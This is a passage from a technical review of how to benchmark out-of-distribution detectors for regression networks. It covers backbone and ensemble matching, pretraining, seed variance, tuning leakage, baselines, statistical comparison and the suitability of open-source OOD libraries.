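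If a method can also run on a frozen backbone, the benchmark should test both versions. Apostolopoulou and colleagues did this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a ResNet-50 already trained on it:

| System | Trainable parameters | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 117.7 million | 78.4% | 0.642 |
| DAB, backbone trained further | 36.6 million | 76.1% | 0.743 |
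| DAB, backbone frozen | 13.1 million | 74.7% | 0.732 |

Freezing the backbone lowered DAB's AUROC by only 0.011, so most of its advantage over the ensemble didn't depend on retraining the backbone. The parameter counts can mislead, because the frozen version still runs the backbone's 23.5 million parameters for every image, and its predictions take about as much compute as those of the other DAB version. The ensemble was also the most accurate classifier of the three, which AUROC on OOD images doesn't measure.

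### Ensembles

A benchmark should compare an ensemble of five with a single network that has as many parameters as all five members together. Otherwise the ensemble's advantage may come from its size. The number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so multiplying every width by $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ gives roughly the right number of parameters. The Wide ResNet above is ten times as wide as the basic design, so the matching single network would be about 22 times as wide. The CIFAR-10 comparison has no such network, so it doesn't show whether five small networks are a better use of 182 million parameters than one large one.

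The benchmark should also compare the ensemble with its own members by running the single-network detectors on each member and averaging the results. This shows what the ensemble adds to a network of the same design. The benchmark can then use the disagreement score to decide when to accept the ensemble's mean prediction and, separately, when to accept one member's prediction. The second use keeps the predictor fixed, so any improvement over the member's own score comes from choosing better which predictions to accept.

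Apostolopoulou and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons on regression. They trained on the UCI energy-efficiency table and used rows from four other UCI tables as OOD inputs. The AUROCs below are averages over ten runs:

| Source of OOD rows | DAB | Ensemble of two | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.982 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.025 | 0.977 ± 0.008 |
| Concrete strength | 0.978 ± 0.011 | 0.898 ± 0.043 | 0.967 ± 0.020 |
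| Protein structure | 0.989 ± 0.017 | 0.875 ± 0.059 | 0.971 ± 0.018 |
| Boston housing | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.888 ± 0.043 | 0.969 ± 0.028 |

They conclude that DAB outperforms the four-member ensemble on all four tests. The averages support this, but the leads are 0.005 to 0.019 and the ranges overlap on every test. If the ± values are standard deviations over the runs, the leads are about 1.4 to 2.3 standard errors. The four tests also share a training table, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

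Going from two members to four raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10, several times DAB's remaining lead. A gain is unsurprising, because a variance estimated from a few predictions is very noisy. If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the variance estimate from $M$ members, as a share of its average, is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 141% with two members, 82% with four and 47% with ten. A larger ensemble might therefore catch up with DAB, but it would need more compute. The comparison supports DAB as the system that needs less compute, but it doesn't establish that distance from a codebook is a better signal than disagreement between ensemble members. The results also don't include prediction errors alongside the AUROCs.

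### Systems with no common backbone

A Gaussian process and an ensemble of decision trees don't share a feature vector with a neural network, so a benchmark can only compare the three as whole systems. Each system makes its own predictions and ranks the same test inputs by its own score. The benchmark then reports each system's mean error on the inputs it keeps at a fixed prediction rate.

Suppose a tree ensemble has a mean error of 3.0 when it answers on every input and 2.6 when it refuses a tenth of them, while a Gaussian process has errors of 3.4 and 2.4. The trees are better if the system must always answer, and the Gaussian process is better if the system can refuse a tenth of its inputs. A user can choose between them using these errors, but the errors don't prove that the Gaussian process has the better detector, because its predictions on the remaining inputs may be more accurate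 for other reasons.

Swapping scores between predictors can help. Once its settings are fixed, a Gaussian process's predicted variance depends only on the inputs, so it can screen the trees' predictions as well as the Gaussian process's own. If it ranks the trees' errors better than the trees' own score does, that is evidence that the score itself is better. Neighbour distance on the table's original columns can also screen both predictors' outputs, so it is a useful common baseline.

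For OOD rows without true outcomes, the benchmark can again report the share that each system accepts. It should also report the compute each system uses for training and per prediction, since the architecture can't be held equal across systems.

### Whether each method should use its best architecture

A benchmark that uses a single backbone can favour some methods over others. In *Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation via High-Dimensional Testing on Latent Representations*, an ensemble of five networks ranked second of eight methods on a small classifier (31,340 parameters per network), with an AUROC of 0.784. On a ResNet-18 it ranked sixth, with 0.581. Models with the same architecture also differed in size, since the Bayesian version of the small classifier had 62,700 parameters.

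*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* finds a similar dependence with many more detectors. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the OOD images resembled the training images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar. On vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, most of the leading scores measured how badly a few main directions reconstruct the features. Measurements of how tightly the features of each class cluster together could also predict which scores would do well on a new network. A regression network has no classes, so these measurements don't apply to it directly.

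These results support testing each method with an architecture that suits it. Users will choose architectures this way, and a method's inventors usually know which ones it works with. A shared backbone can also exclude a method if the backbone's layers don't meet the method's constraints.

The main objection to choosing the best architecture for each method is that it inflates the results. Suppose a method's AUROC is normally distributed across architectures with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of four architectures will on average be about 0.03 above the method's mean, and the best of ten about 0.046 above it. A method tested on ten architectures would then appear to beat an equally good one tested on a single architecture. A method's lead could also come entirely from a backbone that its rivals never used.

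The main result should compare the detectors' OOD scores on a shared backbone, and repeat the comparison on at least one other backbone so that the designer's choice doesn't determine the outcome. A second table can compare complete systems by letting each method use its best architecture, provided that every method gets the same list of architectures and the same compute, and that nobody uses the test results to choose.

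### Pretraining

Many networks are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on the regression task, which makes "unlike the training data" ambiguous. If a network is pretrained on millions of web photographs and then fine-tuned on 20,000 faces to predict age, a landscape is unlike the fine-tuning data but similar to some of the pretraining data.

The ambiguity affects detectors differently. Neighbour distance compares an input only with the features of the 20,000 faces. A landscape can still be far from all of them, perhaps farther than it would be without pretraining, because the backbone has learned to represent landscapes in detail. A generative model pretrained on the same web photographs might assign landscapes a high likelihood and accept them. Comparing the two detectors would then partly measure what their pretraining data contained.

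Pretraining may also explain some differences that look architectural. The vision transformers in the study of training and representation changes were fine-tuned, so their different ranking of scores could come from pretraining as well as the transformer design.

All detectors in a comparison should use the same pretrained weights, and the benchmark should name those weights and their training data. If the training data is public, the designer can search it for copies of the OOD inputs. If it is private, the designer can use OOD inputs recorded after the weights were released. Repeating the comparison on a network trained from scratch would show whether the detectors' ranking depends on pretraining. For images, the untrained scattering features used by Fichera and colleagues are an alternative that takes little compute.

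The error rule avoids much of this ambiguity, because it counts a wrong prediction as wrong whatever the backbone learned earlier. But pretraining can make the predictor more accurate, so a system with pretrained weights still has an unfair advantage over one without them.

### How many seeds and which backbones to report

Training the same network again with a different random seed can change a detector's AUROC more than replacing the detector. Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet ten times on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, eight times to classify news about the world, sport and business, with science and technology news as the OOD set. Accuracy hardly changed, with standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points. The ranges below are the highest AUROC minus the lowest:

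| Score | ResNet: mean | ResNet: range | BERT: mean | BERT: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.858 | 0.033 | 0.711 | 0.357 |
| Largest logit | 0.844 | 0.048 | 0.726 | 0.232 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.783 | 0.230 | 0.781 | 0.083 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.768 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.148 |

On the ResNet, neighbour distance was the best of seven scores with one seed and the worst with another. Szyc and colleagues suggest that feature scores are unstable because they model a distribution in about 2,000 dimensions from only 5,000 images per class. That fits the ResNet results, but on BERT the feature scores were more stable than the other scores. This may be because all eight BERT runs started from the same pretrained features, while each ResNet learned its features from scratch.

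Most of the variation in AUROC comes from the networks rather than the choice of test images. When Szyc and colleagues kept the network fixed and drew a random set of 10,000 OOD images 100 times, the AUROCs varied by only about 0.01. Error bars from resampling the test set therefore leave out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the variation between networks.

Small changes to the network's design can also change which detector performs best. Szyc and colleagues tried three public implementations of ResNet, with accuracies of 94.5%, 93.6% and 92.9%. On SVHN, neighbour distance performed best with the first two and the local outlier factor with the third. The AUROC of the largest logit fell from 0.890 to 0.701. The best detector also depends on the metric. In the supplement, Szyc and colleagues rank the detectors by the true-negative rate at a 95% true-positive rate (one minus FPR95),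 and the best detector differs from the best by AUROC in three of the six combinations of network and OOD set.

The number of seeds determines how small a difference a benchmark can detect. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of $s$ across $n$ seeds, a 95% confidence interval for its mean extends by

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

on either side, where $t_{n-1}$ is the usual factor for small samples. This is about $2.5s$ with three seeds, $1.2s$ with five, $0.7s$ with ten and $0.5s$ with twenty. With a standard deviation of 0.03, five seeds give ±0.037 and ten give ±0.021. Neighbour distance on the ResNet had a standard deviation of 0.149, so even ten seeds leave an interval of about ±0.11. In the classification benchmarks that Szyc and colleagues list, the best detector leads the second best by between 0.001 and 0.025.

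Post-hoc detectors can be compared more precisely because they can score the same trained networks. The designer subtracts one detector's AUROC from the other's for each seed, then computes the confidence interval for the mean difference. If both AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.03 and their correlation across seeds is 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be with separately trained networks. The designer then needs about a fifth as many seeds for the same precision. The reduction is smaller if the detectors respond to different aspects of the network.

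Nobody has measured seed variation this thoroughly for regression detectors. The wide spread among the five networks that Gustafsson and colleagues trained on heart volumes suggests this variation can be large. Small reported leads in regression deserve the same caution. In the simulated regression test in *Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation via High-Dimensional Testing on Latent Representations*, ARHT and an ensemble effectively tied, with AUROCs of 0.735 and 0.732 and no measure of spread. Both are far below the best possible value of about 0.996, which adding up the 128 inputs would achieve.

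Ten seeds are a reasonable standard for tabular data and small images, where training takes little compute, and five are a minimum elsewhere. Every detector should use the same seeds, and the benchmark should publish each seed's result as well as the average. It should also fix the rule for stopping training in advance, because Szyc and colleagues found that AUROC on SVHN kept fluctuating and changing the ranking of detectors after accuracy had levelled off.

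For images, a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained transformer make a sensible pair of backbones. If the detectors rank differently on the two, a second pair with the pretraining swapped would show whether architecture or pretraining is responsible. For tables, two neural networks of clearly different sizes can serve as the shared backbones, with a tree ensemble and a Gaussian process as separate systems. The report should identify the exact code and settings of each network, since "ResNet" could refer to any of the three implementations above. Five independent results for an ensemble of five require 25 separately trained networks. Ensembles that share members will vary less than independent ones, so their error bars will be too small.

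## Tuning detectors without giving away the test

A comparison between two detectors can be unfair even when they share a network, seeds and test inputs, because someone has to choose each detector's settings. These include the number of neighbours for neighbour distance, the number of components for a mixture density, and the number of histogram bins for activation coverage. Every feature score also needs a choice of network layer, and a detector that combines several scores needs a weight for each. If the designer chooses these values by looking at the OOD inputs in the final test, the reported AUROC will be too high.

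Some detectors have many more settings to tune than others. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned five post-hoc detectors for image classifiers. Neighbour distance, ReAct (which caps large activations) and ASH (which sets small ones to zero) have one setting each. VRA, which reshapes low, middling and high activations separately, has three, and a more general version called PLF has seven. The choice of layer multiplies the options. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tried 3,795 configurations of 40 detectors on medical and industrial images, or about 95 per detector. They cite earlier work on Mahalanobis distance in which the best layer for detecting one kind of image artefact could be the worst for another.

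### Data for choosing the settings

The safest approach uses only ID data. A designer can pick the number of mixture components that gives held-out ID features the highest likelihood, or fix every setting in advance, as Gustafsson and colleagues did with four components and ten nearest neighbours. Neither approach can leak information about the OOD test set, but the mixture that fits ID features best isn't necessarily the best detector.

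The usual alternative is to tune on OOD validation data, shifted examples that the designer leaves out of the reported result. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tunes an image detector on OOD images whose classes don't occur in the OOD test set, and notes that earlier studies occasionally tuned on the test samples.

A less obvious mistake is to tune on one half of an OOD dataset and report the result on the other half. Even though no image appears in both halves, the detector is still tuned to what that dataset looks like. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), most methods then drew their tuning images from the same OOD dataset as the reported result. Researchers who train models to cope with new data sources call the equivalent practice oracle selection. *HAROOD* (2025),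 a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensors, warns that it compromises a benchmark's integrity.

Mondal and colleagues show how much the tuning data can matter. They tuned VRA on a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Its AUROC was 0.718 when they tuned it on images of random noise and 0.862 when they tuned it on classes withheld from the training data. Neighbour distance, which has a single setting to tune, scored 0.896 either way. But on an ImageNet classifier, with photographs of plants as the OOD set, it scored 0.638 after tuning on noise and 0.860 after tuning on withheld classes.

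### The three-dataset scheme

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed an early remedy called OD-test. It uses a source dataset for the ID images, a validation dataset for the OOD images used in tuning, and a target dataset for the OOD images in the final test:

1. Fit the detector's underlying model to the source training images.
2. Choose the settings and threshold that best separate held-out source images from the validation dataset.
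3. Measure how accurately the resulting rule separates new source images from the target dataset.
4. Repeat with every compatible choice of datasets and average the accuracies.

Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such combinations for each method, reusing the same classifiers across methods and removing classes that two datasets shared. One method was a network trained directly to tell source images from validation images. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but it averaged only 68% accuracy on a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. ODIN, the best detector on realistic images, averaged below 80%.

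Accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the choice of threshold. A score that ranks the target images well can still have low accuracy if the threshold that suited the validation dataset is wrong for the target. A regression benchmark can avoid this by reporting AUROC for the ranking and setting the threshold separately.

### How much of a tuned gain survives

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a reported gain comes from having seen the dataset it is reported on. They used 11 public ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets. They also trained six architectures on CIFAR-100, with three seeds each, and used six OOD datasets with those.

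They split the ID evaluation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Their within protocol fits the detector on $A$ and $t_a$. Their hold-out protocol fits it on $A$ and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. Both protocols then test on $B$ and $t_b$. If $\hat s_X$ is the score fitted on data $X$, the two results are

$$w(t)=\text{AUROC}\left(\hat s_{A\cup t_a}\mid B,t_b\right),\qquad h(t)=\text{AUROC}\left(\hat s_{A\cup\bigcup_{u\ne t}u_a}\mid B,t_b\right)$$

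The inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of OOD datasets:

$$I=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl(w(t)-h(t)\bigr)$$

The detectors range from one with nothing to tune to neural networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. The untuned score compares the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances to all class means. Lee and Kang give AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance:

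| What the detector fits | ImageNet: within | ImageNet: hold-out | CIFAR-100: within | CIFAR-100: hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear weights on 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on the same 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear weights on the whole feature vector | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

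On ImageNet, the linear fit on features appears to improve on the untuned score by 9.78 points, but it improves by only 2.52 when the target dataset is excluded from the fitting data. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14. The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, the linear fit appears to miss 5% of OOD images on ImageNet but misses 35% of those from an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 26% and 80%.

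Ordinary overfitting to individual images can't explain the inflation, because both protocols test on images the detector never saw. The number of weights explains little of it. When Lee and Kang increased the number of weights on ImageNet from 13 to about 540,000, with the same 13 scores as input, the inflation rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points and the hold-out result barely changed.

Inflation depends more on whether the input reveals which classes an image resembles. Lee and Kang fitted linear weights to the list of distances from an image to every class mean, first in class order and then sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.33 points with the unsorted list and 3.11 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83.

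A short derivation explains the pattern. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average features of OOD dataset $t$ and those of the ID data, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the corresponding average for the other OOD datasets. Assume that all the datasets have the same covariance and measure lengths and angles relative to it. The best linear score for dataset $t$ points along $\Delta_t$ and separates it from the ID data by $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ standard deviations. A score fitted on the other datasets points along $\bar\Delta$, so it separates them by only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between $\Delta_t$ and $\bar\Delta$. The loss is therefore

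$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

For the 13 summary scores, the average length is 1.61 and the average cosine is 0.891, which predicts a loss of about 0.18. The measured loss was 0.17. For 13 random directions in feature space, the averages are 0.55 and 0.403, which predicts a loss of 0.33. The measured loss was 0.41. Over 274 combinations of classifier and input, predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

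Tuning on more datasets reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. With the unsorted list of distances, the inflation on ImageNet fell from 13.65 points when the detector was tuned on one other OOD dataset to 8.33 points when it was tuned on four.

Lee and Kang found that the common practice of choosing a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset did not inflate results. The average difference from choosing it on the other datasets was −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100. However, the designated datasets are also among the reported ones, so the constant was chosen on one of the five ImageNet test datasets and one of the six for CIFAR-100. Tuning the constant also achieved little, with AUROCs of 89.40 and 80.74, almost the same as those of the untuned score.

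All these networks are classifiers, so the study doesn't establish how large the effect is in regression, but the formula doesn't involve classes. Suppose a regression network has ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The tuning shift raises every feature by 1, and the reported shift raises only the first feature, by 2. A linear score fitted on the tuning shift adds up all ten features, and its AUROC on the reported shift is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{20})$, or 0.67. A score fitted on the reported shift would use only the first feature and reach 0.92. Plain distance from the feature means, which isn't fitted on any OOD data, has an AUROC of about 0.70, so tuning on the wrong shift is worse than not tuning.

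### Holding out a kind of shift in regression

In regression, the designer should hold out a whole kind of shift. Two sets of noisy rows made by the same recipe with different random seeds are like two halves of one OOD dataset. Franke and colleagues tuned activation coverage this way, on the same kind of noise as in their test. Suitable pairs look like this:

| Reported shift | Suitable tuning data | Tuning data that give away the test |
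|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Withheld regions of the input | Noise of another size |
| A withheld region of the input | Added noise or uniform samples from a box | Other rows from the same region |
| Low outcomes | High outcomes | A random half of the low outcomes |
| A new hospital | Artificial shifts of the original hospital's scans | Other scans from the new hospital |

If the benchmark includes several kinds of shift, the designer can report results on each one after tuning on all the others. The table's pair of outcome ranges separates tuning from testing less well, because both tests withhold rows by outcome, but it does expose a detector that has learned to flag outcomes in only one direction. Suppose an age predictor is trained on people aged 18 to 64, and the designer tunes the detector on people over 64 and reports results on children. A linear score fitted on the older faces may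 increase with apparent age, in which case it will rank children as more familiar than adults.

The predictor must not train on either range, which leaves it less training data. One alternative is to adapt a method from Mondal and colleagues, who retrain a classifier several times with different classes withheld, choose the settings that detect the withheld classes best on average, and apply them to the original network. For the age predictor, one could train extra networks without ages 55 to 64, tune on that range, and transfer the settings to the main network. This takes little compute for small tables.

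It is unclear how well such settings transfer. When Lee and Kang tried the method with their single constant on CIFAR-100, the result was worse than the untuned score, and the chosen value varied by a factor of ten between sets of withheld classes. This is partly because a constant may depend on the scale of the features. For two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipe, the best values were 0.0761 and 0.0073. It is therefore better to tune settings without units, such as a percentile of the activations instead of an absolute cut-off.

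Every detector should also get the same tuning budget. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tries three settings for ReAct, seven for ASH and 80 for its own method. Suppose all settings are equally good and their measured AUROCs differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of three will look about 0.008 better than average, and the best of 80 about 0.024 better. Tuning on the test inputs adds this lucky gain to the reported result. Separate validation data removes it from the final test score, but a longer search can still find settings that really are better. A benchmark could give each detector 20 trials, for example, and also report results for its default setting to show how much the search contributed.

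Lee and Kang deliberately gave four rival detectors the constants that worked best on the test sets, which put their own untuned score at a disadvantage. A benchmark can include such results in a separate column, as an upper limit on what tuning could achieve.

The alarm threshold should come from ID data alone, as in the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues. If the designer sets it at the 95% quantile of $n$ held-out scores, the true false-alarm rate will differ from 5% by a standard deviation of roughly

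$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{n}}$$

This is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 scores but 4 points with 30 scores, about as many as a tenth of the yacht dataset would provide.

All detectors in a benchmark need the same threshold rule. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors of faults in a simulated moon lander controlled by a trained network. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, compares the lander's next state with the predictions of an ensemble. With its threshold set at the highest score on held-out familiar data, it took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.839 and a threshold at a high percentile, took 49 steps. The false-alarm rate under the maximum-score rule also depends on the sample size, averaging $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ held-out scores.

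### Trivial baselines

A benchmark should include scores so simple that any serious detector ought to beat them. One is the distance from the feature means,

$$S(x)=\sum_j\left(\frac{g_j(x)-\bar g_j}{s_j}\right)^2$$

where $\bar g_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ in the training data. Two others use only the prediction, namely the predicted value $f(x)$ and its distance from the average training outcome, $|f(x)-\bar y|$.

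The predicted value can be hard to beat on an outcome-range split. In the example from the section on rule-made test sets, $y=x+e$ and the designer withholds all rows with $y>0$. A predictor that learns the average of the remaining outcomes at each $x$ still gives higher predictions for higher $x$, so the predicted value ranks the inputs exactly as $x$ does and reaches the best possible AUROC of 0.83. A detector that uses the exact density of the training inputs scores only 0.71.

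On such a test, a complicated detector with an AUROC of 0.80 adds nothing to what a user could learn from the prediction itself. A predicted value with an AUROC far below 0.5 is just as informative, because reversing the score would detect the shift. The designer should fix the direction of each baseline in advance, since choosing it after seeing the result is another way of tuning on the test.

It also helps to run the detectors on data without anomalies. Mittag and colleagues introduced each fault at step 166 in runs of up to 500 steps. For a null test, they took runs without faults and labelled the steps from 166 onwards as anomalous. A fair detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. A detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart had an AUROC of 0.812, because its score rises late in every run. A density-based detector had an AUROC of 0.376, so the same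 kind of drift can also make a detector look worse than it is.

With real faults, the trajectory detector had an average AUROC of 0.901. Mittag and colleagues then compared its scores after each fault with scores from the same steps of fault-free runs, and the AUROC fell to 0.539. Regression data with dates need a similar comparison. A detector trained on spring and summer sensor readings might flag every winter reading because of the cold, even if the sensor works perfectly. Comparing a suspect winter with an earlier, normal one would reveal this. For data without dates, the unshifted control from the section on real test sets can serve as the null test.

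### Comparing detectors

Once the settings are fixed, the designer can compare post-hoc detectors by the difference in their AUROCs on shared networks, as in the previous section. To find an interval for the difference on one network, the designer draws many random samples of the test inputs, with replacement, and recalculates both AUROCs on each one. If inputs come in groups, each sample should consist of whole groups. Mittag and colleagues resample whole runs, and the equivalent for scans would be whole patients.

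An interval also has to reflect the variation that the claim is about. Resampling inputs leaves out differences between training runs, and retraining with new seeds leaves out differences between datasets. Lee and Kang average their three seeds within each architecture, so they count six CIFAR-100 architectures rather than 18 networks. Similarly, a benchmark that applies four kinds of shift to ten tables has 40 results per detector but only ten independent tables.

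Repeated random splits of one table need extra care because their training sets overlap. The usual squared standard error for $J$ splits is $s^2/J$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A common correction replaces $1/J$ with

$$\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

With ten splits that each test on 10% of the rows, this makes the interval about 45% wider.

With few datasets, a detector can easily win on all of them by chance. If two detectors are equally good, the chance that one of them wins on all $n$ datasets is $2/2^n$. This is 0.06 for five datasets, so a sign test, which counts only wins and losses, can't reach the usual 0.05 level. With ten datasets, a detector needs nine wins to reach it. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes that studies typically use only three to five datasets, and the standard rank-based tests are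 hardly applicable to so few.

Many benchmarks nevertheless average each detector's ranks over the datasets. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) attributes this method's popularity largely to its simplicity. But ranks omit the size of each difference, which can reverse a conclusion. Suppose detector A beats detector B by 0.001 AUROC on four datasets and loses by 0.20 on a fifth. A has the better average rank, 1.2 against 1.8, but B's average AUROC is 0.039 higher. Unlike AURC, AUROC has the same scale on every dataset, so there is little reason to convert it to ranks.

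An average rank also depends on which other detectors are in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) gives an example with 20 datasets in which B beats A on ten and A beats B on the other ten by similar margins. Now add methods C, D and E. On the first ten datasets all three fall between A and B, and on the other ten A and B are next to each other. If 5 is the best rank, A averages 2 and B averages 3.5. For $k$ methods on $N$ datasets, the standard test divides the difference by

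$$\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

which is 0.5 here. B is therefore ahead by three standard errors, although nothing about A or B has changed.

This can happen by accident when researchers include several versions of their own method. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) gives an example in which replacing a weakened copy of one time-series classifier with a weakened copy of another reversed the ranking of the two originals and made the difference between them statistically significant.

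Comparing two detectors directly avoids the problem, because other detectors can't affect the difference between them. But ten detectors form 45 pairs, and a few will probably differ by chance. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) mentions comparing each method with one control chosen in advance, which reduces the 45 comparisons to nine. In a regression benchmark, the best control is a trivial baseline such as distance from the feature means. With only three or four datasets, it is clearer to print every difference with its interval and call a detector better only if it beats the control on every dataset.

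## Which open-source code can be trusted for regression

A benchmark with good test sets, matched networks and equal tuning can still give wrong results because of the code that computes the scores. Most public OOD code assumes a classifier. Given a numeric outcome, some of it stops with an error, which does little harm because the user notices. The rest may run without an error and return meaningless scores.

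Code is reliable for regression if it has tests, someone still maintains it, it can reproduce a published number, and it makes no hidden assumptions about classes. The last condition is the hardest to check because a library can pass all its own tests even if they cover only classifiers and never use a numeric outcome.

### The main projects

Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD v1.5 in June 2023. Around October 2023, the README of OpenOOD (2022) still described the code as under construction, and it offered only classifiers as trained networks. OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers 40 methods on six benchmarks, all for image classification. In an undated summary of the repository, *OpenOOD by Jingkang50*, SourcePulse reports a commit within the previous month but no licence in the README, so anyone who wants to reuse the code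 commercially should clarify the licence first.

PyTorch-OOD has a more recent release, version 0.4.0, which pepy.tech's download-statistics page, *pytorch-ood*, dates to 5 October 2026 and lists under the Apache 2.0 licence. Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier, who presented the library in 2022, wrote in *PyTorch-OOD* that they aimed for well-tested and documented implementations. The library's overview page, *Detectors*, lists 35 detectors and marks which ones suit classification and segmentation, but has no column for regression. Two of the detectors most relevant to regression, mixture density and activation coverage, carry a badge marking their code as AI-written.

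Zhang and colleagues, who have a competing library, call PyTorch-OOD's benchmark results potentially unreliable. Some of its OOD images show obvious traces of resizing, and its ImageNet-O images come from a set built to fool one particular network and detector. A regression benchmark can still use PyTorch-OOD's detectors, because these objections concern the test images, which it would replace with its own inputs.

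Some research code already handles numeric outcomes. Franke and colleagues' paper comes with a single-file version of activation coverage for regression. Krumbiegel and colleagues' phepy package visualises detectors that work directly on a table's inputs. The methods from Gustafsson and colleagues and from Raonić and colleagues are also designed for numeric outcomes, so their formulas need no change.

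General uncertainty libraries, such as TorchUncertainty and Lightning UQ Box, also provide scores. pepy.tech's *torch-uncertainty* page lists version 0.13.0 of TorchUncertainty, dated 22 July 2026 and also licensed under Apache 2.0. Users of these libraries should check whether the ensemble variance a method returns includes the predicted noise.

The next table sorts the detectors by whether their formulas make sense for a network with one output.

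| Code | Version or date | Needs no classes | Works after a change | Useless with one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD | v1.5, June 2023 | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance, ViM | Largest class probability, ODIN, GradNorm, relative Mahalanobis distance |
| PyTorch-OOD | 0.4.0, October 2026 | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance, mixture density, ViM, activation coverage | Largest class probability, relative Mahalanobis distance |
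| Franke and colleagues | 2026 | Activation coverage | | |
| Krumbiegel and colleagues | June 2026 | Local outlier factor, Gaussian process, Mahalanobis distance, autoencoders | | |

ViM adds a feature reconstruction error to the logits, so for regression one can keep the error and drop the logits. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. With only one class, the two distances are the same and every input scores zero. GradNorm compares the predicted class probabilities with equal probabilities, and with one class the two are also identical.

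Even for neighbour distance, OpenOOD's evaluator is awkward to use for regression. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the user names one of the library's image datasets and passes in a classifier. It is simpler to save the feature vectors and run the detector on them separately.

### OpenOOD's age experiment

The age predictor that Zhang and colleagues tested is a publicly available convolutional network, which computes a raw score for every age from 0 to 100. A softmax turns the 101 scores into probabilities $p_a(x)$, and the prediction is their weighted sum:

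$$f(x)=\sum_{a=0}^{100} a\,p_a(x)$$

The OOD images came from Textures, a collection of patterns, and Places, a collection of scenes. Zhang and colleagues chose three detectors that need no tuning, with these AUROCs:

| OOD images | Largest class probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.584 | 0.596 | 0.453 |
| Places | 0.397 | 0.415 | 0.637 |

They point out that, on each set, at least one detector beats chance by about 0.1, and they call the experiment strong evidence that the framework applies to new tasks. The experiment does show that the code runs without modification. But each detector scores below 0.5 on one of the two sets, and the averages over both are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.54. Anyone who had to pick a detector before seeing the OOD images would do little better than guessing, even though those images are clearly not faces.

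The disagreement between energy and the largest logit is surprising, because on classifiers they usually behave alike. Writing $f_a(x)$ for the raw scores, the two are related by

$$-E(x)=\max_a f_a(x)-\log\max_a p_a(x)$$

A confident classifier's largest probability is close to 1, so the last term is nearly zero. An age predictor spreads its probability over neighbouring ages. If the spread is roughly normal with a standard deviation of four years, the largest probability is about 0.10, and the last term adds 2.3. A wider spread therefore makes an input look more familiar when scored by energy but less familiar when scored by the largest probability. The AUROCs fit this explanation if the network spread its probabilities more widely on textures than on faces, and more narrowly on scenes.

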